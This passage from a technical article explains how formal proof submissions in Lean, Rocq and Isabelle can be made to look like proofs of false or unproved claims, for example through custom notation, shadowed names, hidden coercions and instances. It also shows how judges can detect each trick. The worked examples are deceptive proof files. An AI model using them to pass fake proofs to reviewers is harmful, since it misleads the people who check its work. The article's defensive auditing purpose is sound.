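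Baliuka's proposal does not address homoglyphs. The linter permits both Greek ν and Latin v, so a contributor can swap them without triggering it. Mathlib runs the linter only on its own files, so anyone judging an outside submission has to run it themselves, using a copy the submitter could not have altered.

Banning non-ASCII characters would be simpler, but mathematicians rely on them. Mathlib writes "divides" as `∣` (U+2223) and absolute values with the ASCII bar `|` (U+007C), which is hard to tell apart from it. Leroy and Davis recommend that programming languages allow more mathematical characters in names, because they make scientific code easier to read. A judge can still be stricter than a library about the statement, its definitions and the notation they use, since this small part of a submission determines what was proved. The judge can permit ASCII and a short list of expected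 symbols there, and look up the code point of anything else.

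## Notation that changes what a statement means

A file that contains only expected characters can still mislead, because users of a proof assistant can give ordinary symbols new meanings. Mathematicians need this ability because different fields use the same symbols for different things, as the Lean Language Reference's *Notations and Macros* points out, and translating everything into one fixed syntax would make difficult work harder. But a submitter can also use notation commands to make a trivial theorem read like a false or unproved statement.

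### Adding syntax in Lean, Rocq and Isabelle

In Lean, a `notation` command extends the parser, defines which term the new text stands for, and usually registers an unexpander so that the printer uses the new text too. Commands such as `infixl` and `prefix` do the same for new operators, which Lean treats like built-in ones. Users can also write macros, which rewrite new syntax into existing syntax, and delaborators, which control how Lean converts a term back into syntax for display. Low-level extensions can replace Lean's syntax completely. For example, the Lean manual consists of Lean files whose syntax resembles Markdown.

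**Rocq**'s `Notation` command also affects both the parser and the printer, as Rocq's *syntax extensions* explains. A notation's author can place it in a scope, a named collection of notations that users open and close. `+` can then mean addition of natural numbers in one scope and of integers in another.

*Inner syntax* describes several ways to change notation in **Isabelle**. The command `notation` attaches text to an existing constant, and `no_notation` removes it. An `abbreviation` is a shorthand that Isabelle expands on input and restores on output. Two less restricted commands are `syntax`, which adds grammar rules "without any sanity checks", and `translations`, which rewrites syntax trees.

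| System | Parser and printer | Parser only | Printer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | `notation` or `infixl` for a named function | a macro with no unexpander | an unexpander or delaborator |
| Rocq | `Notation` | `Notation` with `only parsing` | `Notation` with `only printing` |
| Isabelle | `notation`, `abbreviation`, `translations` with `==` | `notation (input)`, `translations` with `=>` | `syntax (output)`, `translations` with `<=` |

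### A file that proves 2 + 2 = 5

The following Lean file compiles:

```
def plus (m n : Nat) : Nat := m + n + 1

local infixl:65 (priority := high) " + " => plus

theorem surprise : 2 + 2 = 5 := rfl
```

The function `plus` adds two numbers and then adds 1. The next command assigns the symbol `+` to it, with the same precedence as ordinary addition (65). The high priority is necessary because Lean would otherwise try both meanings of `+`, find that both fit `2 + 2`, and stop with an error. The proof, `rfl`, has Lean check by calculation that the two sides are equal.

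The kernel receives this statement:

```
@Eq Nat
  (plus (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 2 (instOfNatNat 2))
    (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 2 (instOfNatNat 2)))
  (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 5 (instOfNatNat 5))
```

The ordinary theorem `2 + 2 = 4` uses the function `HAdd.hAdd`, but this theorem uses `plus`. The kernel computes `plus 2 2` as 5 and accepts the proof, which uses no axioms.

The command `#check surprise` then displays `2 + 2 = 5`. Because the operator stands for a named function, Lean has generated an unexpander for it. The Lean Language Reference's *Custom Operators* says the printer applies this unexpander "at every opportunity", so `plus 2 2` also prints as `2 + 2`. Ordinary addition still prints with a plus sign too, so the file can display both `2 + 2 = 5` and `2 + 2 = 4` as theorems. If the parser reads both texts back, it interprets `+` as `plus` each time and the two statements contradict each other,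 so the file has made Lean Pollack-inconsistent.

Turning off notation exposes the trick:

```
set_option pp.notation false
#check surprise   -- surprise : Eq (plus 2 2) 5
```

This setting disables unexpanders but not delaborators, and users can add their own delaborators, according to Lean's source documentation. A hostile file can register one that prints a plus sign under any settings, even `pp.all`. For suspicious statements, the Lean Language Reference mentions external checkers that print the raw term, unaffected by any notation in the source file.

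The word `local` limits the operator to the current file or section. A judge who imports the file into a new one and runs `#check surprise` there will see `plus 2 2 = 5`. If the submitter leaves out `local`, importing the file also imports the operator.

### When the source and the output disagree

A rule that affects only the parser makes the source file misleading but leaves the output accurate. The Lean Language Reference's *Notations* gives an example of a notation that discards part of what the user writes. A submitter could use the same feature like this:

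```
notation:35 p:36 " and " _q:35 => p

theorem both : 2 + 2 = 4 and Goldbach := rfl
```

Lean discards whatever follows `and` without interpreting it, so `Goldbach` needs no definition as long as the text fits the grammar. The source appears to claim two results, but Lean displays only `2 + 2 = 4`. Lean generates an unexpander only when the notation stands for a named function and uses each of its parts exactly once. If the submitter of `surprise` had assigned `+` to an unnamed function instead of `plus`, Lean would likewise have displayed the function itself.

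A rule that affects only the printer has the opposite effect. This Rocq file tells the printer to display "less than or equal to" as "less than":

```
Notation "x < y" := (le x y) (only printing) : nat_scope.

Theorem t : 3 <= 3.
Proof. exact (le_n 3). Qed.
```

In the source, `t` is the true statement that 3 is at most 3, but `Check t` displays `3 < 3`. The parser has not changed, so Rocq still interprets a typed `3 < 3` as strictly less. Rocq allows several printing-only meanings for the same text even within one scope, so one printed symbol can stand for several relations. When more than one notation fits a term equally well, Rocq uses the one declared last. Importing a library again redeclares its notations, so import order can change how a theorem looks. The command `Unset Printing Notations` makes Rocq display `le` by name.

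Comparing the source with the output catches a notation rule that works in only one direction, but not the operator in `surprise`, which changed both in the same way.

### Overloaded symbols and precedence

A symbol can have several meanings, each defined by its own rule. Lean keeps the rule that matches the longest stretch of text or, if there is a tie, the one with the highest priority. If rules are still tied, the elaborator tries each remaining reading and accepts the text only if exactly one elaborates without error.

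The manual illustrates this with `infix:65 " + " => Or`, which lets `+` also mean "or". After this command, `True + False` is a proposition, but `2 + 2` is still a natural number, because only one reading fits the types in each case. This makes spot checks unreliable. A judge who evaluates `2 + 2` and gets 4 still doesn't know what `+` means between two propositions, or between two values of a type the submitter defined.

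Isabelle also uses types to choose between readings. Its parser lists every possible syntax tree, discards those that fail type-checking, and reports an error if more than one remains. By default it warns about ambiguity, but a file can switch the warning off. In Rocq, the open scopes help determine how notation is read, so `2 - 3 = 0` can be a true statement about natural numbers, where subtraction stops at zero, or a false one about integers.

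Precedence determines how Lean groups symbols when the author leaves out parentheses. Even the standard rules can surprise a reader. The text `¬A ∧ B = (¬A) ∧ B` looks like a claim that two identical formulas are equal. But equality binds more tightly than "and", so Lean reads it as `¬A ∧ ((B = ¬A) ∧ B)`. A submitter can choose a precedence that produces a more useful surprise:

```
def Yields (p q : Prop) : Prop := p → q
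infixr:40 " ⇒ " => Yields

theorem loose : 0 = 0 ∨ 1 = 1 ⇒ 2 = 3 := Or.inl rfl
```

By convention, implication binds more loosely than "or", and Lean's own arrow follows this rule. A reader will therefore take `0 = 0 ∨ 1 = 1 ⇒ 2 = 3` to mean that if 0 = 0 or 1 = 1, then 2 = 3, which is false. But the new arrow has precedence 40, higher than the 30 for "or", so Lean groups the text as `0 = 0 ∨ (1 = 1 ⇒ 2 = 3)`, which is true because 0 = 0. Every symbol has its usual meaning, and the definition of `Yields` is correct.

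The printer adds parentheses only where the grammar needs them, so it displays the theorem as the submitter wrote it. With notation off, Lean prints `Or (Eq 0 0) (Yields (Eq 1 1) (Eq 2 3))`, which makes the grouping clear. In the notation declarations, an operator with a higher precedence number binds more tightly in Lean and Isabelle, but less tightly in Rocq.

### Notation from another file

The declaration may not be in the file the judge is reading. Suppose the submitter moves `plus` and its operator into a file called `Setup.lean` and removes the word `local`. The main file then contains only this:

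```
import Setup

theorem surprise : 2 + 2 = 5 := rfl
```

A Lean operator is available in every file that imports the declaring file, directly or indirectly, unless its author restricts it. A `scoped` operator takes effect only after a file opens the operator's namespace, so the visible clue may be an ordinary line such as `open Setup`. Similarly, in Rocq, if a file opens a scope outside any section, the scope also opens in files that import that file, so the meaning of `2 - 3 = 0` can change without any edit to the file that contains it.

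Large imports make this difficult to check by eye. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The file that states the theorem imports more than 900 files from an AI-generated library, totaling over 250,000 lines of code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement needs. But under Lean's import rule, a notation declared in any of the imported files could affect how the statement reads, so a search for notation has to cover all of them.

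### Seven Lean files that build

In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, the pseudonymous writer Sonny tested seven small files in Lean 4.34.1. All seven build successfully, and five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Sonny ran the usual automatic checks on them: listing the axioms of each theorem, rechecking the stored proofs with leanchecker, and running the independent checker nanoda with only the three standard axioms permitted.

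| Apparent claim | How the file gets there | Axioms listed | leanchecker | nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | an ordinary proof | none | accepts | accepts |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | declares the claim as an axiom | `Demo.bad` | accepts | rejects |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | leaves the proof as `sorry` | `sorryAx` | accepts | rejects |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | uses a number system with one element | `propext` | accepts | accepts |
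| 2 + 2 = 5 | changes how natural numbers add | none | accepts | accepts |
| 1 is prime | uses a faulty definition of "prime" | `propext` | accepts | accepts |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | turns off the kernel's check | none | rejects | rejects |

Three of the misleading files pass both kernel checks and use no suspicious axioms. Sonny's identity does not matter much, because all three results follow from Lean's documented rules.

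The file with one number uses the type `Fin 1`, which contains the natural numbers below 1, so its only element is 0. Lean interprets a numeral in `Fin n` as its remainder after division by *n*. Both 2 and 5 therefore stand for 0, so the theorem states that 0 + 0 = 0.

The file that changes addition registers a new type class instance, which the elaborator uses to decide how natural numbers add. It contains no notation command, and `+` still expands to `HAdd.hAdd`. Turning notation off would produce `Eq (HAdd.hAdd 2 2) 5`, which doesn't reveal the new instance. The command `#synth Add Nat` does reveal it, because it displays the instance that Lean currently selects. In May 2025, Jason Rute posted a two-line version in the Zulip Chat Archive that replaced addition with multiplication and proved `1 + 0 = 0`. Both `#check` and `#print` displayed the theorem without any sign of the change.

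The definition of "prime" omits the condition that the number be at least 2, so 1 counts as prime. The kernel accepts all three theorems because each is true under the definitions and types in its file. A judge has to examine those definitions and types to see that each theorem differs from the one its text suggests.

### Finding and banning syntax declarations

A judge can begin with a text search of the submission and of every imported file that does not come from a trusted library:

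```
grep -rnE 'notation|infix|prefix|postfix|syntax|macro|elab|unexpander|instance' --include='*.lean' .
```

This finds the declarations in all the Lean examples above, along with many harmless lines, but it misses any declaration that a program constructs while Lean runs. A list of known exploits in the Zulip Chat Archive includes programs that change what Lean's keywords do, as well as local instances that change what a notation means.

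The proof assistants can also show the notation in force. Rocq's `Locate "+"` lists the meanings of a symbol, and Isabelle's `print_syntax` displays the whole grammar, which can be very long. Hovering over an operator in Lean's editor displays a description, but the operator's author may have written it, so a submitter can describe `plus` as "addition of natural numbers".

*LeanParanoia*, a checker for Lean, automatically rejects source code that contains forbidden patterns, which by default include `local instance` and `local notation`. Users can permit particular patterns and exempt trusted libraries such as Mathlib. The tool works even when nobody has written a trusted copy of the statement. Its documentation warns that it cannot guarantee soundness and recommends comparing critical proofs with a trusted statement.

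Text patterns are easy to evade. A literal search for `local notation` does not match the `local infixl` in `surprise`, and it misses even `local notation` if the submitter types two spaces between the words. The ban also targets the less disruptive form of the command. Authors use `local` to keep a convention from spreading into other people's files. A submitter who drops the word avoids the ban, but the notation then affects every file that imports the declaration.

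People disagreed about the value of such precautions long before AI systems wrote proofs. In a January 2012 message to the Isabelle mailing list, Matthias Schmalz mentioned the confusion of "False" with "True". Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, replied that he had never seen soundness bugs in a prover spoil work, but had often seen unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or irrelevant theorems do so. Mark Adams agreed that those were the greater worries. But he expected companies to outsource proofs one day, and thought commercial pressure would tempt some contractors to cheat. He also warned that checking a proof in another system doesn't help if both systems' printers have the same weakness.

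Banning custom notation would cause people checking their own work a good deal of inconvenience and bring little benefit. For a stranger's submission, the judge can limit the ban to the theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on. Custom notation inside a proof does no harm, since the reader can skip the proof. A submitter who needs such notation can enclose it in a section that ends before the final statement. The judge can still accept notation from a trusted library in the statement, because its authors had no reason to disguise this particular theorem. If the judge has written the statement independently, a tool such as comparator will detect changed notation, so no ban is needed.

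## Familiar names with new definitions

Even if a judge bans custom notation, a submitter can give a familiar name a new definition, which programmers call **shadowing**. Proof assistants allow several definitions to share one short name because mathematicians use words such as "prime" and "degree" for more than one concept. A search for look-alike characters doesn't detect shadowing because the name is spelled exactly as a reader expects.

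### How a short name finds its definition

Each definition has a full name that shows where its author put it. Lean authors group definitions into namespaces, and a definition called `Prime` inside the namespace `Submission` has the full name `Submission.Prime`. In Rocq, a full name starts with the library and the file, so the full name of `nat`, the type of natural numbers, is `Corelib.Init.Datatypes.nat`. In Isabelle, it starts with the name of the file, which Isabelle calls a theory.

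People mostly write short names, and the elaborator works out which definition each one stands for. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Identifiers*, Lean searches in roughly this order:

1. variables that the statement itself introduces, starting with the innermost
2. variables that an earlier command declared for the whole section
3. definitions in the current namespace, then in the namespaces around it
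4. definitions in namespaces that the file has opened

If several opened namespaces contain the same name, Lean uses the types to choose between the definitions, as it does for overloaded symbols. In an example from Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Interacting with Lean*, `add` joins two strings but computes the exclusive "or" of two truth values. Authors can also give an existing definition a new short name. `open Nat renaming mul → times` makes `times` stand for `Nat.mul`, and `export` creates aliases that also work in files that import the current one.

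In Rocq, the most recent definition or import wins. The Coq tutorial *Basic library files and modules management* defines `foo` as 42 in one module and as `true` in another. Importing the second module changes the meaning of `foo` without an error or warning, and importing the first again changes it back. Adding a prefix does not always help, because if two modules each contain a submodule called `ABC`, the meaning of `ABC.alice` can also depend on the import order. The tutorial recommends importing outside libraries before one's own files, so that the libraries cannot shadow one's own names. This order is wrong for a judge, because it gives the submission's names priority over the library's.

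All of these systems reject a second definition with the same full name, but they differ in what they display when two definitions share a short name.

| System | Same full name twice | Meaning of a shared short name | Default display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | error | the current namespace's definition, if it has one | short for that definition, longer for the other |
| Rocq | error | the latest definition or import | short for the latest, longer for the other |
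| Isabelle | error | the latest definition | longer for both |

The Rocq source code in OCaml's *package rocq-runtime* shows how the printer chooses a name. It starts with the last part of the full name and adds prefixes until the result denotes the right definition in the current context. An example in the Rocq manual shows the effect. After the command `Definition nat := bool`, Rocq displays the number 0 as having type `Datatypes.nat`. The library's type now has the unfamiliar name, and the new type appears as plain `nat`. A submitter could then prove this:

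```
forall x y z : nat, x = y \/ y = z \/ x = z
```

The displayed theorem appears to state that among any three natural numbers, two are equal. It is true because `nat` now has only two elements, `true` and `false`.

Isabelle's default is safer because its `names_unique` setting lengthens a displayed name until no other definition shares it, so both the new definition and the old one stand out. But a submitted file can turn the setting off.

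### Goldbach's conjecture for odd numbers

This Lean file defines its own `Nat.Prime` inside a namespace:

```
import Mathlib

namespace Submission

def Nat.Prime (p : ℕ) : Prop := p % 2 = 1

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (e : n % 2 = 0) :
    ∃ p q, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p + q = n :=
  ⟨1, n - 1, by unfold Nat.Prime; omega,
    by unfold Nat.Prime; omega, by omega⟩

end Submission
```

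The theorem reads like Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. `Nat.Prime` is the full name of Mathlib's definition, so even a reader who knows the library has no reason to suspect a different one. But the new definition's full name is `Submission.Nat.Prime`, and inside the `Submission` namespace Lean finds it before Mathlib's. Under this definition, every odd number is prime, so the proof can always write an even number *n* as the sum of 1 and *n* − 1.

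A judge who adds commands just before `end Submission` gets these results, with the assumptions about *n* left out:

| Command | Output |
|---|---|
| `#check goldbach` | `∃ p q, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p + q = n` |
| the same, after `set_option pp.fullNames true` | `∃ p q, Submission.Nat.Prime p ∧ Submission.Nat.Prime q ∧ p + q = n` |
| `#print Nat.Prime` | `def Submission.Nat.Prime : ℕ → Prop := fun p => p % 2 = 1` |

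The short display matches the source, and it parses back to the same statement because the parser and printer follow the same rule for names. The submission uses no custom notation or unusual axiom. The display is misleading only inside the namespace. In a new file that imports the submission, `Nat.Prime` means Mathlib's definition again, so `#check Submission.goldbach` displays `Submission.Nat.Prime` without any special setting.

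### Theorems that outlast a definition

A name can also change its meaning over time. HOL Light identifies constants by simple names, without namespaces, and rejects a second definition of the same name while the program runs. Users who want to change a definition normally reload their whole formalization.

In Stateless HOL, Wiedijk (2011) let users undo a definition instead, which made the basic library take about 15% longer to load. The kernel distinguishes the old `X` from the new one, as HOL4 does with an internal pointer, but the printer shows both as `X`. An old theorem therefore still appears as `X = 0` after the user has redefined `X` as 1. Pollack pointed out this problem.

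Wiedijk proposes a small change to the printer. Before printing a constant, it would compare that constant with the one its name currently stands for. If they differ, the printer would display something like `<obsolete theorem>` instead. Wiedijk did not build this, because the experiment was about the kernel.

The change would help users who redefine a constant and later come across an old theorem, although they could no longer read it. It would do little against a submitter who removes the library's definition of "prime" and substitutes another. The printer would mark the library's theorems as obsolete, but the submitter's theorem would look normal because it uses the current definition. A ban on removing definitions, such as Kubota's in R0, prevents both problems.

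Saved text can become outdated even in a system with such a ban. A Rocq log may contain the line `foo = 42`, but after another import, `foo` may stand for something else. A judge should therefore display a theorem again in a known context instead of relying on a log or screenshot.

### Names that nobody defined

Some names in a statement have no definition at all. When Lean finds an unknown name in the header of a definition or theorem, it can turn the name into a variable, which it calls an automatic implicit parameter. This saves authors from declaring every type variable, but it also hides spelling mistakes:

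```
def maxSize : Nat := 4096

inductive Safe : Nat → Prop where
  | intro (n : Nat) (h : n ≤ maxSzie) : Safe n

theorem all_safe (n : Nat) : Safe n :=
  Safe.intro n (Nat.le_refl n)
```

The definition appears to call a number safe if it is at most 4096. But the author mistyped `maxSize` as `maxSzie`, and Lean treats the misspelled name as a new variable. The rule therefore reads "for every `maxSzie` and every *n*, if *n* is at most `maxSzie`, then *n* is safe". This makes every number safe, because `maxSzie` can be the number itself. Lean displays the theorem as `Safe n`, with no sign of the mistake. `#print Safe` reveals the mistake, because the type of `intro` contains an extra `{maxSzie : Nat}`.

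The same mistake directly in a theorem's statement usually does less harm. If the theorem holds for every value of `maxSzie`, it also holds for 4096, so the author has proved more than they intended. The mistake is riskier in a definition, because a variable in a rule like `intro` makes the condition easier to satisfy.

At first, Lean did this only for single lower-case or Greek letters, as Lean's *Auto Bound Implicit Arguments* describes. The developers later extended it to longer names. The Lean Language Reference's *Headers and Signatures* lists two settings, both on by default. Turning off `relaxedAutoImplicit` restricts the feature to names with a single character followed by any number of digits, so Lean would reject `maxSzie` but still accept `N`. Turning off `autoImplicit` disables the feature, so every unknown name causes an error.

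Mathlib turns off automatic variables for its own files. When Eric Wieser proposed this in an August 2023 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, he called the feature a "footgun" for both newcomers and experienced users. He had to turn it back on in 317 files to keep the library compiling. But Kevin Buzzard wrote in a May 2024 thread in the archive that he always turns both settings on. Arthur Paulino, also in the archive, suggested a compromise in which Lean would warn authors about each automatic variable and offer a button to declare it.

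Rocq has the opposite default and treats an unknown name as an error. Since version 9.2, it also suggests similar names. Coq's *implicit arguments* explains that authors must first list the names that may become variables, then use a backquote to mark where they may do so. The command `Generalizable All Variables` removes the first requirement, but the manual warns that typos can then have confusing results. Isabelle is more permissive and turns any unknown name in a lemma into a variable.

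A judge can turn off `autoImplicit` for a whole Lean project. Legitimate files that depend on the feature will then fail until someone declares the missing variables. The setting can be turned back on in any file, so the judge also needs to search the submission for `autoImplicit`.

### Checking the names in a statement

The easiest general check is to print full names. Lean does this with `pp.fullNames`. Isabelle has `names_long`, which others suggested when Lars Hupel asked on its mailing list how to print full names every time. Rocq (2026) introduced `Printing Fully Qualified` in version 9.2. In earlier versions, a judge can use `Locate` to list every definition that shares a short name, with the current meaning first.

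Displaying full names can also avoid errors in how the printer shortens names. In a 2023 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Mario Carneiro noted that Lean printed an alias instead of the original name even where the alias did not apply. Mac Malone found that the output was correct with full names turned on.

One command prints full names, but the output is longer and the reader has to know which names to expect. Mathlib has both `Nat.Prime` and a general `Prime` for many algebraic structures, and either would be correct in Goldbach's conjecture. Submitters can also add definitions to a library's namespace under names the library doesn't use, so a name like `Nat.AlmostPrime` could come from Mathlib or from the submission.

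The judge can next **go to the definition**, using the editor or a command such as `#print`. This takes seconds for one name, but the definition may use other names the submitter defined, and the judge has to check those too.

A program can **list every constant in the statement**, so that the judge does not overlook one. A thread in the Zulip Chat Archive contains a program by Yicheng Tao that looks up a theorem by its full name and prints its statement. This variation prints each constant and the file that declares it:

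```
import Mathlib
import Submission
open Lean

#eval show CoreM Unit from do
  let info ← getConstInfo `Submission.goldbach
  for c in info.type.getUsedConstants do
    IO.println s!"{c} {← findModuleOf? c}"
```

For `goldbach`, the program prints about fifteen lines. Most are for logic and arithmetic, and one is `Submission.Nat.Prime (some Submission)`. The program reads the internal term directly, so notation and short names cannot affect the result. It covers only the statement, so the judge has to run it again on each definition from the submission. It runs after Lean has imported the submission, so hostile code could still interfere. A separate program that reads an exported copy of the term avoids this risk but takes longer to set up.

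Finally, the judge can **compare the list with the trusted library**. The judge then needs to read only the submitter's own definitions and any unfamiliar ones from the library. The judge must download the library independently, because a submitter could supply an altered copy of Mathlib with the same file names and a different `Nat.Prime`. The judge should also use the version the submission was written for, since libraries rename and revise their definitions. Downloading and building a large library takes computer time, but the judge can reuse it for later submissions.

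## Parts of a statement that the printer hides

A judge can look up every name in a displayed statement and still misread it, because the printer leaves out parts of the internal term. An **implicit argument** is a part that the system infers from the source and normally omits from its output. Printers also hide many types and coercions, because a term with everything written out is too long to read.

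### One statement at two lengths

By default, Lean displays the statement `2 + 2 = 4` in five symbols. Lean's tutorial also prints it with implicit arguments and universe levels turned on and notation turned off, which expands each symbol as follows:

| Symbol | Full form | Items |
|---|---|---|
| `=` | `@Eq.{1} Nat` | 3 |
| `+` | `@HAdd.hAdd.{0, 0, 0} Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd.{0} Nat instAddNat)` | 11 |
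| `2` | `@OfNat.ofNat.{0} Nat (nat_lit 2) (instOfNatNat (nat_lit 2))` | 8 |
| `4` | `@OfNat.ofNat.{0} Nat (nat_lit 4) (instOfNatNat (nat_lit 4))` | 8 |

The numbers in braces are universe levels, and `nat_lit` marks a raw numeral. The last column counts everything except brackets and `@` signs. Because the 2 appears twice, the full statement has 38 items. Each extra `+ 2` on the left adds 19 items. A sum of eleven 2s takes 23 symbols at the default settings and 209 items in full.

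Most of the extra text is information a reader would assume anyway, such as that the numbers are natural numbers and `+` is ordinary addition. According to the tutorial, the short form is enough for everyday work. But a submitter can exploit the reader's assumptions by changing one of the hidden items.

### Types of numerals and variables

Lean accepts this theorem because it treats the numerals as natural numbers, whose division rounds down:

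```
theorem half : 1 / 2 = 0 := rfl
```

Lean displays `1 / 2 = 0` without the type, so someone thinking of fractions will read a false statement. After `set_option pp.numericTypes true`, Lean prints `(1 : Nat) / (2 : Nat) = (0 : Nat)`. The same setting reveals that the earlier proof of `2 + 2 = 5` is in the one-element type `Fin 1`.

Lean normally prints the type of a variable after "for all" but not after "there exists". If a theorem states that some integer *x* satisfies *x* + 1 = 0, Lean displays `∃ x, x + 1 = 0`, which would be false if *x* were a natural number. The setting `pp.funBinderTypes` adds the missing type.

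Isabelle hides the types of all variables by default:

```
lemma all_equal: "(x::unit) = y" by simp
```

The type `unit` has only one element, so any two of its elements are equal. Isabelle displays this lemma as `?x = ?y`, which looks like a claim that any two things are equal.

Rocq normally prints `forall x y : unit, x = y`, but a file can suppress the type. The command `Implicit Types x y : unit` makes Rocq assume that type for variables named `x` or `y`. The printer then omits the type wherever it matches, leaving `forall x y, x = y`, as Coq's chapter on implicit arguments explains. Authors use the command to avoid writing `nat` after every `n` in a long file about arithmetic.

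### Coercions before and after an operation

A **coercion** is a conversion between types that the system inserts automatically, such as from natural numbers to integers. Its position can change the result. Suppose *m* is 2 and *n* is 3, both natural numbers, in a Lean statement about integers:

| Source | Display | Order of steps | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `((m - n : Nat) : Int)` | `↑(m - n)` | subtract, then convert | 0 |
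| `(m - n : Int)` | `↑m - ↑n` | convert, then subtract | −1 |

In Lean, a small arrow marks a conversion between types, such as from natural numbers to integers. With that conversion, ↑(a - b) subtracts before converting, while ↑a - ↑b converts before subtracting. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so when a is less than b, the first expression is zero and the second is negative. Lean's display distinguishes them only by the placement of the arrows and parentheses.

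The arrow also omits the target type. In an August 2022 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive about an earlier version of Lean, Anne Baanen described having to add the type to each coercion by hand after copying a goal. Floris van Doorn usually had to delete the arrows and did not want Lean to print types by default. In current Lean, the `pp.coercions.types` option adds the types. Turning off `pp.coercions` replaces the arrow with the name of the conversion function.

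Rocq gives the reader less to go on. According to the documentation of Rocq's printer, it skips a coercion wherever the context determines the type. A submitter can make use of this:

```
From Stdlib Require Import PeanoNat.

Inductive num := Num (n : nat).
Definition value (x : num) : nat :=
  match x with Num n => 2 * n end.
Coercion value : num >-> nat.

Theorem all_even : forall x : num, Nat.Even x.
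Proof. intros [n]. exists n. reflexivity. Qed.
```

`Nat.Even` takes a natural number, so Rocq inserts the coercion `value`, which doubles the number stored in `x`. Rocq hides coercions by default, so the theorem appears to state that every number is even. After `Set Printing Coercions`, Rocq displays `Nat.Even (value x)`. The judge still has to read the definition of `value`, because the name doesn't indicate that it doubles the number.

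### Instances that change an operator

Lean stores the meaning of `≤` in a type class instance, which it passes to the operator as an implicit argument. Honest authors choose unusual meanings too. Lean's tutorial defines `≤` on lists as "is a prefix of", which makes `[1] ≤ [2]` false. A submitter can do something similar with numbers:

```
local instance divides : LE Nat := ⟨fun a b => a ∣ b⟩

theorem three_four : ¬ 3 ≤ 4 := by
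  show ¬ 3 ∣ 4
  decide
```

Here `≤` means "divides", and 3 does not divide 4. Lean displays `¬3 ≤ 4`, even in a new file that imports this one. A local notation would not affect the display in the new file, but the instance is part of the theorem, and the printer still hides it. Turning on `pp.explicit` shows `@LE.le Nat divides` instead of the usual `@LE.le Nat instLENat`. The judge has to know which name to expect, because a submitter could have named the instance `instLENat'`.

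A submitter can also supply the implicit argument by hand, without declaring an instance:

```
theorem three_four' : ¬ @LE.le Nat ⟨fun a b => a ∣ b⟩ 3 4 := by
  show ¬ 3 ∣ 4
  decide
```

The display is again `¬3 ≤ 4`. A search for the word `instance` finds nothing, and every constant in the statement comes from Lean's own library. A judge who checks the list of constants only for the submitter's definitions will therefore miss the change. A judge can notice it because the list includes `Dvd.dvd`, the divisibility relation, and the displayed statement doesn't mention divisibility.

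Rocq can hide an operation in the same way. In an example from its manual, `Commutative nat` means that a particular operation on natural numbers is commutative, but doesn't show which one. With `Set Printing Implicit`, Rocq displays `@Commutative nat nat_op`, and the definition of `nat_op` shows that the operation is addition.

### Universe levels

Lean arranges types in levels called **universes** to avoid paradoxes. The type of natural numbers belongs to `Type`, also called `Type 0`, while `Type` itself belongs to `Type 1`. A definition can apply to many levels, and the display usually omits the ones an author chose:

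```
def Fits.{u, v} (α : Type v) : Prop :=
  ∃ (β : Type u) (f : α → β), ∀ x y, f x = f y → x = y

theorem large : Fits.{1, 1} Type :=
  ⟨Type, id, fun _ _ h => h⟩
```

`Fits α` states that some type β at level *u* has enough elements to match each element of α with a different one. When *u* = 1, `Fits Type` is trivially true, because β can be `Type` itself. When *u* = 0, it is false, because no type at level 0 has enough elements to match each type at that level with a different one. Lean displays both statements as `Fits Type` unless `pp.universes` is on.

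Hiding universe levels affects few statements outside set theory, category theory and logic. In a 2022 thread, users wanted Lean's documentation to show the levels for `cardinal.lift`, a Mathlib function that moves a cardinal number from one universe to another.

### Hypotheses from elsewhere in the file

A theorem can depend on an assumption that its author declared many lines earlier. In Lean, a `variable` command can introduce one:

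```
variable (h : 2 + 2 = 5)
include h

theorem strange : 1 = 2 := by omega
```

`#check strange` displays `strange (h : 2 + 2 = 5) : 1 = 2`, which includes the hypothesis `h`. Someone who reads only the last line of the source misses that hypothesis and sees a proof that 1 = 2. Older versions of Lean added a section variable like `h` to a theorem whenever the proof used it, without an `include` command. The `deprecated.oldSectionVars` option, listed in seasawher's *Options*, lets a file restore that behavior.

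In Isabelle, the output can omit the assumption as well:

```
context
  assumes h: "(1::nat) = 2"
begin

lemma strange: "(3::nat) = 4"
  using h by simp

thm strange

end
```

Inside a context that assumes `1 = 2`, `thm strange` displays `3 = 4`. According to Isabelle's manual, the printer leaves out hypotheses that the current context already assumes. The setting `show_hyps` displays them all. After `end` closes the context, the assumption becomes part of the theorem and Isabelle prints `1 = 2 ⟹ 3 = 4`. A judge should therefore display a theorem after its context has closed. The same advice applies to sections in Rocq.

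Isabelle's display can also hide an assumption in a type variable's **sort**, the set of classes that any type substituted for the variable must belong to. The library theorem `?x ≤ ?y ∨ ?y ≤ ?x` holds only for types in the class `linorder`, where any two elements are comparable. The default display omits the class, so the theorem seems to apply to sets ordered by inclusion, where it is false. The `show_sorts` option displays the class.

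### Settings and their defaults

The defaults below come from Lean's source documentation, Rocq's *printingFlags.ml* in version 9.2, and Isabelle's manual. A dash means the system has no separate setting for that part.

| Part of the statement | Lean | Rocq | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| implicit arguments, including instances | `pp.explicit`: off | `Printing Implicit`: off | — |
| types of numerals | `pp.numericTypes`: off | — | `show_consts`: off (goals only) |
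| types of variables | `pp.funBinderTypes`: off | `Printing Use Implicit Types`: **on** | `show_types`: off |
| classes of type variables | — | — | `show_sorts`: off |
| coercions | `pp.coercions.types`: off | `Printing Coercions`: off | — |
| universe levels | `pp.universes`: off | `Printing Universes`: off | — |
| hypotheses from the context | — | — | `show_hyps`: off |
| proofs inside a statement | `pp.proofs`: off | — | — |
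| full names | `pp.fullNames`: off | `Printing Fully Qualified`: off | `names_long`: off |
| terms behind notation | `pp.notation`: **on** | `Printing Notations`: **on** | — |
| most of these together | `pp.all`: off | `Printing All`: off | — |

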